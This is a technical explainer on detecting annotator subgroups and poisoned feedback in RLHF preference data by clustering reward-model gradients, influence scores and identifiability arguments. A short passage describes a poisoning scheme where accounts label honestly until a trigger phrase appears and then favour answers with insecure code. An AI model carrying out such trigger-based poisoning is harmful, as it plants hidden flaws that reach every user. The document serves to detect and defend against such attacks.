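# Using reward-model gradients to find hidden annotator subgroups and poisoned feedback

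## Preference data, reward models and per-example gradients

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate answers and records which one is better. The prompt, the two answers and the choice make up a comparison. A second model, the reward model, learns from many comparisons to give each answer a score, and the developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

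Suppose a developer has several hundred thousand comparisons and suspects that the annotators did not all judge in the same way. Some may have different values from the rest, and a few may have labelled in bad faith to make the finished model misbehave. The data doesn't record which annotator belongs to which group, but the developer can compute a gradient for each comparison. The gradient is a long list of numbers that describes how the comparison would change the reward model, and annotators who judge alike might produce similar gradients. Other methods condense each gradient into a score that estimates how much the comparison helps or harms the trained model.

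### From a choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference data for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chose them with a screening test and gave them written instructions. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Each pair of answers in a ranking became one comparison, so a ranking of nine answers produced 36 comparisons. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so disagreement was common.

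Other projects ask annotators for a rating, for instance on an eight-point scale, though Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce it to a binary choice before training. Many projects buy their comparisons from a vendor. Lambert sketches one of the smaller contracts, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks and the developer may never deal with the annotators. When several people judge the same answers, the pipeline may also merge their judgments, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists as a separate step. If the pipeline merges them by majority vote and the developer keeps only the result, later analysis can't recover the minority's choices.

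The standard reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how choices come about. Each item has a positive strength p, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r turns this into a logistic function of the difference in scores. For a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

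Only the gap matters: adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. To produce the scores, developers usually take a language model and attach a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into one number. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to minimise the average, over all comparisons d, of the Bradley-Terry loss:

ℓ(d; θ) = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

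If the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, it gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer two points below, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation, not a claim that human values are a single number. The loss has no term for who made the choice, so one set of scores has to fit everyone in a mixed pool of annotators.

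The reward model then judges answers in place of the annotators. In InstructGPT, the language model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. A pattern that the reward model picks up from a few annotators can therefore affect the answers that every user gets. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

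### The per-example gradient

The per-example gradient of a comparison is the vector of rates at which its loss changes as each parameter of the reward model changes:

g(d) = ∇θ ℓ(d; θ)

The gradient for a single comparison has one entry for every parameter being trained. A positive entry means that raising the parameter would lower the probability the model gives to the recorded choice, so a training step on that comparison lowers the parameter. The vector is the residual (one minus the probability of the recorded choice) multiplied by a direction that depends on the prompt and the two answers. Ordinary training keeps only the average of these vectors over a batch, so anyone who wants the individual ones must capture them during training or compute them afterwards. A gradient signature is one of these vectors used to describe the comparison it came from.

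Gradient similarity indicates how training on one comparison affects another. A small training step on one comparison changes the loss on the other in proportion to minus the inner product of their gradients, so learning the first choice helps the model predict the second when the inner product is positive and makes it harder to predict when the inner product is negative. Many attribution methods, which estimate how training examples affected a model's behaviour, build on this quantity. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main families of these methods and finds that they share per-example gradients, some compression or rescaling, and a score for each pair.

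The full gradient vector is unwieldy for a model with billions of parameters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a form of fine-tuning that also shortens it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has 16.8 million entries; at rank 16, B and A have about 131,000 between them. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model this way in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, and each gradient had 42 million entries. Such a gradient describes a comparison only through the weight changes that LoRA permits. At the start of training, B is all zeros, so the gradient entries for A are also zero.

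### The influence score

A comparison's gradient gives the direction of its effect on the model, but not whether that effect is good or bad. The influence score provides a way to judge this by measuring the effect on a chosen quantity, such as the loss on a separate validation set. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the score from robust statistics to estimate how that quantity would change if one training example counted slightly more.

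Retraining the model once per example would answer the question directly, at a prohibitive cost. Koh and Liang instead add the example's loss to the average training loss with a tiny extra weight ε, approximate the training loss near its minimum by a quadratic, and work out how the minimum moves. The parameters shift by −H⁻¹g(d) per unit of ε. Multiplying that shift by the validation gradient v gives the score:

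I(d) = −vᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

The training gradient g(d) is the push that the comparison exerts on the parameters. It is small when the model already predicts the choice with confidence. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Its inverse shrinks the push in directions where the other training data tightly constrain the parameters and enlarges it where they do not. Koh and Liang call this constraint the "resistance" of the other training points. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the same push moves the parameters a hundred times further in the second. The validation gradient v converts the resulting shift into a single number, the rate at which the validation loss rises or falls.

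A positive score means that giving the comparison more weight would raise the validation loss, so by that measure the comparison is harmful, while a negative score means that it helps. Removing one of n comparisons is equivalent to setting ε to −1/n, so the estimated change in validation loss is −I(d)/n. All this assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex, twice-differentiable loss. The loss of a neural reward model is not convex in the model's parameters, and developers commonly stop training after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. For these models, the score is therefore an approximation that needs testing.

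What the score measures depends on the validation set. To look for annotators who favoured long answers, Min and colleagues built a validation set in which the chosen answers were both helpful and short, so that comparisons rewarding mere length would tend to raise the loss. This dependence is a problem when annotators' values differ. If every validation comparison comes from people who like blunt answers, an honest annotator who likes careful answers will tend to get harmful scores, as will a saboteur, because the score measures conflict with the validation set, whatever the cause.

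### Four causes of disagreement

If a method picks out a set of comparisons that differ from the rest, at least four kinds of annotator behaviour could explain the difference.

Some annotators hold stable values that others do not share. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives the example of a pool in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced caveats. If annotators split this way on a single pair of answers, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the direct answer scores log(60/40), or about 0.4, higher. This represents a mild preference for directness that may not match anyone's in either group. Both groups' labels are sound. A developer who finds such a subgroup might train separate reward models, let users choose between styles, or openly decide that one preference should govern. Deleting the minority's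 comparisons as noise would impose the majority's preference without disclosing that decision.

An annotator near the end of a long shift may make careless errors by skimming the answers or judging them by a few keywords. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten people with experience of annotation projects, who tended to see errors as good-faith mistakes of this sort. The remedies they list are feedback, retraining and filtering out annotators. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates random from systematic variation among annotators. Purely random errors should not form a cluster, but careless habits can be systematic, since someone who scans for keywords will make the same mistake repeatedly.

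Much of the annotator pool may also share a bias, such as length bias, which is a preference for longer answers regardless of quality. Annotators with this bias might be asked to compare two answers about when a train leaves, and choose four paragraphs with the wrong time over one line with the correct time. If nearly everyone has the bias, dismissing annotators does little good, so the developer has to change the instructions or correct for length in the data or the training. Agreement between annotators doesn't rule out a shared bias because, as Harvey and colleagues point out, people can agree while all misreading the concept they are supposed to judge.

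Poisoned feedback is deliberate. For example, a few accounts might judge honestly until a prompt contains an agreed phrase, and then always choose the answer with a security flaw in its code. Better instructions would not help, so the developer needs to remove everything those accounts supplied, retrain, and look for accomplices. Harvey and colleagues note a large body of research on crowdworkers who game annotation tasks, but a worker who cheats to save effort is a poor guide to this threat, because a poisoner wants a particular change in the model and has good reason to look diligent the rest of the time.

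A developer who mistakes a minority of annotators for attackers silences that minority. The opposite mistake may lead the developer to build a separate reward model for the attackers. Harvey and colleagues also recount how annotation managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, though the tasks were more likely at fault.

Error and legitimate disagreement are not always easy to separate. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) lists verbosity among the matters of taste on which annotators differ, so a liking for long answers counts as a bias in one study and a legitimate preference in another. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and as signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs. For Coyne, the distinction would depend on the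 annotators' role, which gradients cannot determine. A departure from the designers' judgements is an error if the annotators are meant to extend those judgements to new cases, but it may be what the designers need to hear if the annotators represent the public.

Some disagreements do not come from differences between people. Some prompts allow two valid readings, and a forced choice between equally good answers can split any pool of annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some recorded choices reflect no underlying preference. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) says it is difficult to tell whether a given disagreement stems from differing opinions, low confidence or inconsistent work.

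### Anonymous and linked data

How well a developer can separate these causes depends partly on whether the data record which comparisons came from the same person. Linked data do this with an identifier for each person, which can be a random code and doesn't need to include a name, age or nationality. Anonymous data have no such identifier.

*MixDPO* (2026) describes datasets with and without annotator information. PRISM and Community Alignment recruited annotators broadly and collected information about them. Community Alignment had 3,196 annotators before filtering for English. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, a common testbed for reward models, draws on about 115 annotators, but the public release has no annotator information for individual comparisons.

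If the data link each comparison to its annotator, a developer can average the gradients of all the comparisons one person labelled. Averaging should reduce the effect of particular prompts and preserve more of what is consistent in the person's judgement. Asking the same annotator the same question twice gives stronger evidence, but linked data may not include such repeats. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) analyses both repeated and anonymous choices. Without repeats or links, a single choice could reflect either a firm preference or chance.

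The developer with the unlabelled file therefore has three questions to answer. The first is whether the comparisons contain enough information to separate the groups, since no method can recover a distinction that the data lack. The second is whether gradients reveal this information or mostly reflect the prompt's topic and the answers' length. The third is whether anyone can compute the gradients and influence scores for a large reward model accurately enough, and with little enough compute, to justify acting on them.

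## What the gradient of a comparison says about the annotator

An annotator contributes only the choice to a comparison, so the gradient can carry information about the annotator only through that choice. A short derivation separates the effect of the choice from the rest of the gradient.

### The gradient of one comparison

Let Δ be the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻). The loss is −log σ(Δ), and its derivative with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)). By the chain rule, the per-example gradient is:

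g(d) = −(1 − σ(Δ)) · [∇θ r(x, y⁺) − ∇θ r(x, y⁻)]

The factor 1 − σ(Δ) is the residual. It is 0.5 when the two answers have equal scores and close to 1 when the model gave the rejected answer a much higher score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this weighting as a form of implicit hard-example mining, since choices the model already predicts with confidence contribute almost nothing to training. The bracket is the direction in parameter space that widens the score gap fastest.

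The algebra is simplest for a linear reward, r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), where φ is a fixed list of features. A developer gets a model of this kind by freezing the language model and training only the final scoring layer. The gradient of a linear score is the feature vector itself. Call the two answers A and B, let z = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B), and let q be the probability that the model gives to A. Then:

- if the annotator chose A, g = −(1 − q)z
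- if the annotator chose B, g = +qz

The vector z depends only on the prompt and the answers. The annotator's choice determines the sign and therefore which residual applies. Two people who make the same choice on the same pair produce identical gradients, whatever their reasons.

Suppose that someone asks whether two painkillers are safe to take together. Answer A is cautious and recommends asking a pharmacist, while answer B just answers the question. Three quarters of the annotators choose the cautious answer 90% of the time, and the remaining quarter choose it 10% of the time. Over many such judgements, the pooled model learns 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) compares this kind of training to assuming a single user who holds the average preference of the pool. With q at 0.70, the gradients are:

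| Annotator's group | Choice | Gradient, in units of z | Share of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Cautious | −0.30 | 67.5% |
| Majority | Direct | +0.70 | 7.5% |
| Minority | Cautious | −0.30 | 2.5% |
| Minority | Direct | +0.70 | 22.5% |

A clustering algorithm would find two perfectly tight clusters here, but only one for each possible choice. The cluster at +0.70 is 75% minority and 25% majority. If the developer deleted it as suspicious, the minority would lose 90% of its labels and the majority 10%. Without links between comparisons, the developer could not use the gradients to tell minority labels from majority labels within that cluster. In real data, the clusters would be less tidy because every comparison has its own z, and single gradients may cluster by subject matter before they cluster by choice.

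### Averaging over one person's comparisons

With linked data, the developer can average each person's gradients. The expected average is 0.9 × (−0.30) + 0.1 × 0.70 = −0.20 for a member of the majority and 0.1 × (−0.30) + 0.9 × 0.70 = +0.60 for a member of the minority. Each average equals the model's predicted probability of the cautious answer, 0.70, minus the rate at which that person chooses it. Weighted by group size, the two averages sum to zero (0.75 × −0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60), as they must once training converges.

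These averages separate the groups with few labels. Single gradients within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the average of ten has a standard error of about 0.095, while the gap between the groups is 0.80. Only about one annotator in 600 would have an average on or beyond the midpoint between the groups, compared with one in ten with a single label.

The gradient from an annotator who flips a coin would average 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20, in the same direction as the minority's but a third as long. A method that compares only directions would therefore group careless annotators with a sincere minority, and telling them apart by length takes more labels.

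The calculation also assumes that all ten labels concern the disputed matter. If only one comparison in twenty involves caution and the others have no component along z, ten labels include an average of 0.5 relevant comparisons. About 60% of annotators then have none, and the gap between the group averages along z shrinks from 0.80 to 0.04. The standard error is about 0.025 for a majority member and 0.046 for a minority member, so the groups overlap heavily. Each annotator would need 200 labels for the expected number of relevant comparisons to return to ten. The same dilution is more extreme for a poisoner who misbehaves only when a rare phrase appears.

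More labels from an annotator help only if they cover the preferences being estimated. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) analyses groups of people with linear Bradley-Terry preferences. Its bound on the error in one person's estimated preferences depends on the direction that the person's comparisons cover least, so a thousand judgements about recipes may do little to establish someone's attitude to medical caution. The algorithm therefore groups people conservatively, joining two only if the difference between their estimates, plus an allowance for the error in each, is below a threshold.

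Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ran a controlled test with real pairs of answers from PRISM. They removed any existing preference along one direction in the model's representation and planted two groups with opposite preferences along it. They then fitted a linear reward with a shared part and a correction for each person. If a correction starts at zero, its first training step is in the opposite direction to that person's average gradient, so the method uses much the same information as the gradient. With a planted signal half as large as the typical difference between two answers, a direction fitted to each person predicted 88% of held-out choices, compared with 57% for a single direction fitted to everyone. This was a favourable case because the planted disagreement was present in every comparison. On the annotators'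 actual choices, the personal corrections brought no reliable improvement.

### Annotators as clients

A closely related problem arises in federated learning, which trains one model on data that stay on many separate devices, such as phones. A server sends the current model to each device, or client. Each client returns an update computed from its own data, and the server averages the updates. The server has no access to the data, so it can only use the updates to work out which clients resemble each other.

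An annotator can be treated as a client in federated learning, with their comparisons as the local data and the annotator-average gradient as the update. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats each person who supplies preferences as a client, but it groups people by how well each of several models fits their choices rather than by comparing gradients.

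The result about gradients comes from Sattler, Müller and Samek (2019), in *Clustered Federated Learning*. One of their motivating examples is a dispute over taste: half the clients find people with glasses attractive and half do not, so no single model can suit everyone. They also list adversaries who alter their own data as a special case. Let R₁ and R₂ be the average losses of two groups, and a₁ and a₂ their shares of the data. Training on the pool converges to a stationary point θ*, where the gradient of the pooled loss is zero:

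a₁∇R₁(θ*) + a₂∇R₂(θ*) = 0, and therefore ∇R₁(θ*) = −(a₂/a₁)∇R₂(θ*)

Either both groups' gradients are zero, which means the model has converged for both, or they point in opposite directions. The painkiller example fits the formula, since −0.20 = −(0.25/0.75) × 0.60. If every client has enough data, the cosine similarity of two clients' gradients (their inner product after scaling both to length one) is 1 within a group and −1 across groups. The argument requires only that the pooled gradient is zero, so it holds for neural networks as well as linear models.

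The evidence that annotators form distinct groups is that individuals within each group have similar gradients. Opposite group averages alone do not prove it. The weighted gradients of all annotators sum to zero, so even a random split would produce two halves with exactly opposite averages.

Sattler and colleagues also use gradient length to decide whether to split the clients. If one model can fit everyone, each client's gradient shrinks towards zero along with the pooled one. They tested this with two clients and images of handwritten digits. When one client held the digits 0 to 4 and the other held 5 to 9, both clients' updates shrank during training. When both held all the digits but each had different labels swapped, the pooled update still went to zero, while the larger of the two clients' updates stopped shrinking and even grew.

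How much data each client needs depends on its relative error, which is the length of the sampling error in its gradient divided by the length of its group's true gradient. The theorem requires this ratio to be below 1 for every client. With two groups, it guarantees a correct split if every ratio is below about 0.71. In the painkiller example, ten relevant labels give a typical ratio of 0.47 for a majority member and 0.16 for a minority member. The minority is easier to identify because it is further from the pooled compromise. Under the one-in-twenty dilution, ten labels give a majority member a typical ratio of about 2.5, well outside the guarantee.

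These are worst-case conditions. In simulations with random errors, Sattler and colleagues found correct splits almost every time, even with ratios above 1. In their experiments with swapped image labels, 20 images per client were enough for handwritten digits, while the harder CIFAR-10 photographs took about 500. Separating annotators may well take more examples per person, because people's preferences, unlike the swapped labels, aren't perfectly consistent.

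With three or more groups, the gradients still balance but need not be opposite. The gradients of three equally weighted groups might point 120 degrees apart, giving a cosine similarity of −0.5. For k groups with negligible sampling error, the theorem guarantees that the clients can be split in two so that any two on opposite sides have a similarity of at most cos(π/(k−1)). This limit is −1 for two groups, 0 for three and 0.5 for four, so the guarantee weakens as the number of groups grows. The method therefore splits the clients in two, trains a separate model for each part and repeats the test. With four groups of clients on CIFAR-10, each using its own permutation of the labels, three rounds of splitting raised accuracy from about 20% to nearly 60%.

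The first split can miss a group whose preferences match the pooled model's predictions. If a third set of annotators chose the cautious painkiller answer 70% of the time, as the pooled model predicts, their expected gradient would be zero, and any direction in their measured averages would be noise. The developer might detect them only after splitting off another group and retraining, which would move the model's prediction away from 70%.

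### What changes in a deep reward model

The linear example holds the direction z fixed and assumes that many people judge the same kind of pair. Neither condition holds when training updates all of a reward model's layers and each prompt may appear only once.

Memorisation can hide a minority of annotators by shrinking their residuals. In the painkiller example, the minority's direct choices keep a residual of 0.70 because other people chose differently on the same pair and no single score gap can satisfy everyone. If each pair has only one label, a large enough model can fit every label, including the minority's, and all the residuals fall towards zero. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe, an earlier method for personalising rewards, correctly predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of new ones, even with a frozen language model underneath. Hardly any training comparison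 then has a residual above one half. The developer can avoid this by training on part of the data and computing gradients on the rest.

The choice of checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in training, also affects the result. At the start of training, when the model gives the cautious answer a probability of 0.50, the two annotator averages are −0.40 and +0.40. If the model overshoots to 0.95, they are +0.05 and +0.85. The cosine similarity between the groups flips from −1 to +1, although the gap between their averages stays at 0.80. Subtracting the pool's average gradient from each annotator's restores the averages to −0.20 and +0.60, so a developer who stops training early should centre the gradients before comparing directions.

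Centring can't fix everything in a deep model, because the reward gradients of the two answers change as the parameters move, so gradients from different checkpoints are not directly comparable. Researchers have dealt with this in several ways. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) groups people by measurements taken at one fixed reference model before any joint training, with only 20 examples per person. Its task is easier in one respect, since each person also states how much weight to put on goals such as helpfulness and honesty. In *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (2023), each client keeps its own model and repeatedly looks for other clients whose gradients at that model resemble its own. TracIn, an attribution method described in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026),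 adds up inner products of gradients over several checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate.

The last approach needs saved checkpoints, which an outside auditor may not have. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) treats attribution from the finished model alone as a separate problem, common when one party trains the model and another investigates it. A developer who controls training can also record per-example gradients as training runs, as *Traceprop* (2026) does. During the first pass through the data, the model has not yet trained on each comparison when its gradient is recorded, which avoids memorisation. However, the model changes slightly from batch to batch, so two annotators' average gradients are comparable only if their comparisons are spread evenly through training.

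Gradient length is another source of distortion. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) showed that the length depends on the residual and on how far apart the two answers are in the model's internal representation. For the final scoring layer, it is exactly the product of the two. Among pairs with nearly equal residuals, gradient length still rose steadily with that distance. On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, reasoning pairs had the shortest gradients on average. The answers in these pairs often differ by a single decisive error and have nearly identical representations. If an annotator handles both coding and safety prompts, their average gradient may therefore mostly reflect the safety prompts.

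A common remedy is to compare gradients by cosine similarity, which ignores length. *Form Over Content* notes that one widely used method for selecting training data does this to stop long answers from dominating. But scaling every gradient to length one before averaging also discards the residual. In the painkiller example, the group averages become −0.80 and +0.80, which are just as easy to separate but no longer balance when weighted by group size. Xie and colleagues instead divide each comparison's loss by the distance between its two answers, relative to a running average. Applying that correction to annotator averages would preserve the residual.

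### Prompts seen and values held

Two annotators with identical values can have different gradients because they judged different prompts. Suppose two members of the cautious majority work on separate queues, one medical and one legal, and the feature differences in the two fields are at right angles to each other. Their average gradients are −0.20 along the medical direction and −0.20 along the legal one, so their cosine similarity is zero, even though they would agree on every prompt.

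Errors in the reward model can also create clusters of annotators who don't disagree with anyone. Suppose everyone prefers worked examples in answers about tax 80% of the time, but the model so far predicts only 60%. Everyone in the tax queue then has an average gradient of −0.20 in that direction, as large as the majority's in the painkiller dispute, so the tax annotators form a cluster. Further training should remove it, as in the test with separate sets of digits, but the usual single pass through the data may end before that happens.

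Sattler and colleagues divided news articles among 20 clients so that each had articles on only one of four topics, and trained a small language model to predict the next word. Their method recovered the four topics exactly, which they present as a success. This result is useful for someone who wants specialised language models. For a developer looking for people with different values, the same clusters would be a false discovery, because the clients had articles on different topics but no opinions.

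*A survey on Clustered Federated Learning* (2025) classifies clients giving different labels to the same inputs as a form of concept shift, and distinguishes this from differences in the inputs themselves. *FLUX* (2025) points out that statistics computed from the inputs alone can't detect such a shift. Gradients can detect it because they depend on the label, but they also depend on the inputs.

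*FedRC* (Guo, Tang and Lin, 2023) tested four existing clustering methods on CIFAR-10 data divided among 100 clients, who differed in their mix of image classes, in visual style (20 kinds) and in which of three labelling rules they followed. None of the methods separated the clients by labelling rule. Three tended to group data by image class, and two of those also grouped it by visual style.

Those four methods do not cluster by gradient direction, but Guo and colleagues also tested one that does, by Sattler and colleagues, in a second experiment with 300 clients. They gave it the correct number of clusters and tested the resulting models on balanced data for each labelling rule. It reached 29% accuracy, while one pooled model reached 30%. Guo and colleagues' own method, which scores a cluster by how well its model predicts each label relative to how common that label is in the cluster,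 reached 64%. Accuracy is only an indirect measure of whether the clusters were right, but a method that had found the three rules should have clearly beaten the pooled model.

Preference data can have the same problem, particularly when people write their own prompts. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) found that participants' identities partly predicted their topics. Older people, for example, asked more about elections and travel. Of the tested links between identity and topic, 11% were statistically significant after controlling for the type of conversation the researchers had requested. The paper illustrates the confound with a hypothetical case in which men ask more about aliens and one model happens to have little knowledge of them. Men would then seem to dislike that model, when the cause was the topic.

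PRISM also offers a way around the problem, because people from different backgrounds often asked nearly the same thing. One group of matching prompts, on whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Even people who had asked the same question still differed in their preferences.

Developers who commission their own data can create overlap between annotators by giving them all a common set of comparisons, or at least by assigning prompts at random. On a shared comparison, subtracting the annotators' average gradient from each annotator's gradient leaves only the difference in their choices. If existing data has little overlap, a simulation can show how much of the clustering the prompts explain. The developer keeps each annotator's prompts and answers, replaces each recorded choice with one drawn at random from the pooled model's probabilities, retrains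 the model, and repeats the clustering. The simulated annotators all share one set of preferences, so any clusters that appear must come from the prompts, the model or chance.

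## Which subgroups the labels can identify at all

Each gradient depends only on a comparison and the current reward model. If two populations of annotators would produce the same data, they would also produce the same gradients, influence scores and clusters, however many labels the developer collects in total. The data therefore limit what a clustering method can find, mainly through how many labels each person supplies and which responses the labelling form allows.

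Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Estimating an identifiable quantity may still take more data than anyone has, but no method can determine an unidentifiable one from that kind of data alone.

### One anonymous choice per person

Saravanan and colleagues analyse one question at a time, meaning a prompt with a fixed pair of answers. Each annotator has a stable type, which can include values, habits and ways of reading the instructions. When asked, an annotator prefers the first answer (+1), prefers the second (−1) or has no strict preference (0). Three quantities describe the population:

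- The average preference, μ, is the mean response.
- The persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance between annotators in their own average responses. It is zero if everyone has the same tendencies, however erratic those are.
- The non-binary mass, α, is the share of responses that express no strict preference.

A form that forces a choice hides the zeros. Saravanan and colleagues assume that an annotator without a preference flips a fair coin, so the probability of a label for the first answer is (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in this formula. Their theorem states that anonymous forced choices determine μ, but are compatible with every non-negative α and τ that satisfy:

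α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The proof first derives both inequalities by averaging a constraint on each annotator over the population. For example, someone who has no preference 60% of the time can't have an average response above 0.4 or below −0.4. The proof then constructs populations that reach every permitted value of τ. If all annotators are identical, τ is zero. If some always prefer the first answer, some always prefer the second and the rest never have a preference, τ reaches its maximum. Mixing these two populations produces every value in between, with μ and α unchanged. Finally, the proof shows that any of these populations can be swapped in on one question without changing the labels on the others. Anonymous labels on other questions therefore don't help determine τ, unless the developer assumes some relationship between the questions.

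At least two other populations would produce the same anonymous labels as the 75/25 split in the painkiller example, whose groups choose the cautious answer 90% and 10% of the time:

| Population | Cautious labels | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses the cautious answer 70% of the time | 70% | 42% | 42% | 0 | 0 |
| The 75/25 split | 70% | 42% | 18% | 0.48 | 0 |
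| 52% always cautious, 12% always direct, 36% with no preference | 70% | 42% | 18% | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Any test that uses only anonymous labels to tell the uniform population from the split one must be wrong at least half the time for one of them. Clustering gradients is such a test. The uniform population contains no subgroups, but it would produce the same two clusters as the split one, in the same proportions.

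### Repeats and abstentions

Asking the same person the same question twice distinguishes the uniform population from the split one. In the uniform population, a person's two labels differ as often as two strangers' labels do, 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. In the split population, members of both groups contradict themselves only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which strangers disagree always exceeds the rate at which people contradict themselves by τ/2. In the split population, τ is 0.48 and the difference is 42% − 18% = 24 percentage points.

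A developer needs few repeated answers to detect a gap this large. If 100 people answered the painkiller question twice, about 42 would change their answer in the uniform population and about 18 in the split one, with standard deviations of about five and four. A developer could therefore collect anonymous labels for most of the data and repeated answers only for a small calibration set.

The calculation assumes that a person's two responses are independent once their type is fixed, which fails if people remember their first answer and repeat it. If half the people in the uniform population did this, self-disagreement would fall to 21%, and the developer would estimate τ at 0.42 when the true value is zero. Persistent disagreement can also have causes other than different values, such as a habit of scanning for keywords or a saboteur who always picks the same side.

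Repeats cannot distinguish the 75/25 split from the last population in the table, where more than a third of people have no preference. An abstention button can, because 36% of responses would be abstentions in that population and none would be in the 75/25 split. Abstentions alone are not enough either, because τ could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.84 if nobody abstained on the painkiller question. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 512 anonymous labels per question, up to 64 repeats and up to 64 responses with an abstention option. The simulations tested whether a rule could correctly choose between treating disagreement as noise, personalising the model and asking for more information. A rule that used only anonymous labels stayed near chance, and only the combination of repeats and abstentions reliably recovered all three decisions. The simulated annotators followed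 the theory's assumptions exactly, whereas real ones might abstain to save effort.

Two labels per person also don't determine the group sizes. If 60% of annotators chose the cautious answer 98.3% of the time and 40% chose it 27.6% of the time, the rates of disagreement would still be 42% and 18%. A third label distinguishes the two populations, because all three labels would be cautious for 54.7% of people in the 75/25 population and 57.8% in the 60/40 one. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) shows that 2m − 1 labels per person are enough for m groups, with no assumptions about how each group behaves, so two groups require three labels. Each person's labels must be independent draws from their group's behaviour. They can be repeats of one question or comparisons that the developer assigns at random.

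Asking varied questions can reduce the number of labels needed per person. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) shows that (2m − 1)/(k − 1) labels per person, rounded up, suffice for m groups if the response patterns in every set of k groups are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Five groups need nine labels per person in the worst case but only three if all five patterns are independent. A single two-way question can't reduce the number this way, because at most two response patterns to it can be linearly independent.

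These results concern the make-up of the population, but placing a particular person in a group can take more labels. In the painkiller example, someone who chose the direct answer in two out of three repeats has a 75% chance of belonging to the minority.

### Opposite preferences and three-way choices

Reward models assume that questions are related, because they apply the same parameters to every prompt. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask whether this structure makes anonymous labels enough to identify subgroups. In their analysis, an answer's score is a weighted sum of known features, and each person has their own vector of weights, β. The analysis assumes an unlimited number of people but only one binary choice from each.

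In their counterexample, half the people have weights β and the other half have −β. For any pair of answers, the two halves' choice probabilities average to exactly 50%, the same as for people with no preferences.

The same symmetry affects unequal groups. Let t be the majority's score gap on some pair, and suppose that a quarter of annotators have exactly opposite preferences. The share of labels that agree with the majority's preference is:

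0.75 σ(t) + 0.25 σ(−t) = 0.5 σ(t) + 0.5 × 0.5

The right-hand side describes a population in which half the annotators share the majority's preferences and half choose at random. The two populations produce the same label probabilities for every pair of answers, so anonymous binary labels cannot distinguish a quarter of annotators with opposing values from half who aren't paying attention.

A choice among three answers can reveal subgroups whose opposite preferences cancel out in pairwise choices. Suppose one answer has a long warning, one has a short warning and one has none, with feature values of +1, 0 and −1. Annotators who don't care about warnings choose each answer a third of the time. If half the annotators have a weight of +2 and half have −2, they choose the short warning only 12% of the time. Both populations split evenly between the long warning and none when those are the only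 two options.

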